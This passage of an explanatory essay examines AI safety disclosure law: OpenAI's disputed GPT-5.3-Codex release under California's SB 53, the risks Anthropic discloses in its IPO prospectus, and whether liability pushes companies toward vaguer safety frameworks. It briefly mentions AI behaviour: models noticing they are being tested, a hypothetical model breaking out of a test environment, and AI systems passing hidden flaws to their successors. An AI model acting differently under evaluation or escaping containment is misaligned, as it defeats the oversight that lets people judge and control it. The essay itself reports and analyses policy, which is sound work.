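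OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card.

Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

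In a safety case, OpenAI would have to show that the model fell below the limit, so its lack of a good test would count against it. But in a suit under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI broke its framework, so the same uncertainty would help OpenAI. If the clarification changed what the framework required, SB 53 obliged OpenAI to publish the modified framework and justify the change within 30 days. OpenAI had no further duty if the clarification only explained what the framework already meant.

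There has been no public outcome. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Bonta later told TheWrap that his office was looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, but apparently did not mention this model. The Midas Project repeated its allegation in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which lists the release under "Evading the rules".

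Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires little more than that companies choose a safety plan, be honest about it and follow it. The law still has some value. In 2024, Anthropic quietly removed its promise to define ASL-4. If it did so today, it would have to publish a reason, provided the removal counted as a material change.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic made its share prospectus public in late October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

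Some of the warnings bear directly on Anthropic's published safety numbers. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, quote a version of the filing that Reuters saw in September, which says models' possible awareness of tests "creates a significant limitation" on Anthropic's ability to assess their safety. It adds that some capabilities may be discovered only after a model has caused a serious incident. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic describes its release decisions as judgement calls and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

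CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds a warning that AI models building their successors could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect or repair.

A company has more reason to disclose risks in a prospectus than in an advertisement, because investors who lose money can sue over a risk it left out. Its lawyers therefore prefer to list too many risks rather than too few. A long list doesn't fully protect the company, though, because American courts have allowed investors to sue when a company described a risk as something that might happen after it had already happened. For example, if a company wrote that its models "could" break out of a test environment when it knew that one already had, it might mislead a reasonable reader into thinking this had never happened.

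Like a risk report, the prospectus describes dangers without having to conclude that they are small. It is less useful than a risk report for judging those dangers, because its general warnings don't include probabilities, thresholds or the results that would stop a release. The September version also omitted how much Anthropic spends on safety research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* argues that in the filing Anthropic still plays down the danger, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and tries to sound like a normal company.

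### Does liability make companies vaguer?

A company that can be sued for a false statement has a reason to say less. One objection in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban on misleading statements discourages companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all, since silence is probably safer. Vague language is also safer, because a court could more easily find "fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests succeed" false than "very low but not negligible".

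SB 53 addresses part of this problem. It states that voluntary reporting had been inconsistent and insufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. A large developer can't avoid liability by saying nothing, because omitting the required summaries is itself a violation.

SB 53 does more to prevent companies from staying silent than to prevent them from being vague, because it lists the subjects a developer must cover without saying how precisely. A company could write that it "conducted extensive evaluations and found that risks remained within acceptable levels", and a court would have to decide whether that summarises the results.

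Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may make things worse, since a precise rule is easier to break than a loose one. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is some evidence of this. OpenAI's defence relied partly on the ambiguity of its own wording, and would have been much harder to make if the framework had said exactly which models needed which safeguards.

California's fines seem too small to explain much of the vagueness in companies' safety frameworks by themselves. A 10% chance of the maximum fine costs a company $100,000 on average, or 0.02% of revenue for the smallest company with these duties. Suits by several states or by investors could cost far more. Frameworks were also vague before SB 53 took effect, as the SaferAI study showed, so the new laws can't have been the main cause. Fear of consumer or securities suits might have contributed.

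Liability also discourages exact conclusions more than exact test results. A company can safely write "Testers made 3,000 attempts and 2 succeeded, which does not establish our target of 0.1%" if it is true, because later events can't make it false. "Our model blocks 99.93% of attacks" is riskier because it sounds like a prediction about real use. A cautious lawyer would therefore allow the first statement and remove the second. System cards already largely follow this pattern, with pages of scores followed by a judgement in words.

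Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring companies to report a fixed set of details with each number, such as the claim, the threshold, the sample size and the model version. They could also penalize a company more for omitting one of these details than for honestly reporting that it missed a threshold. Otherwise a company that sets a strict threshold and misses it might be penalized more than one that never sets a threshold. New York's new office could try this first, if its rulemaking power extends that far.
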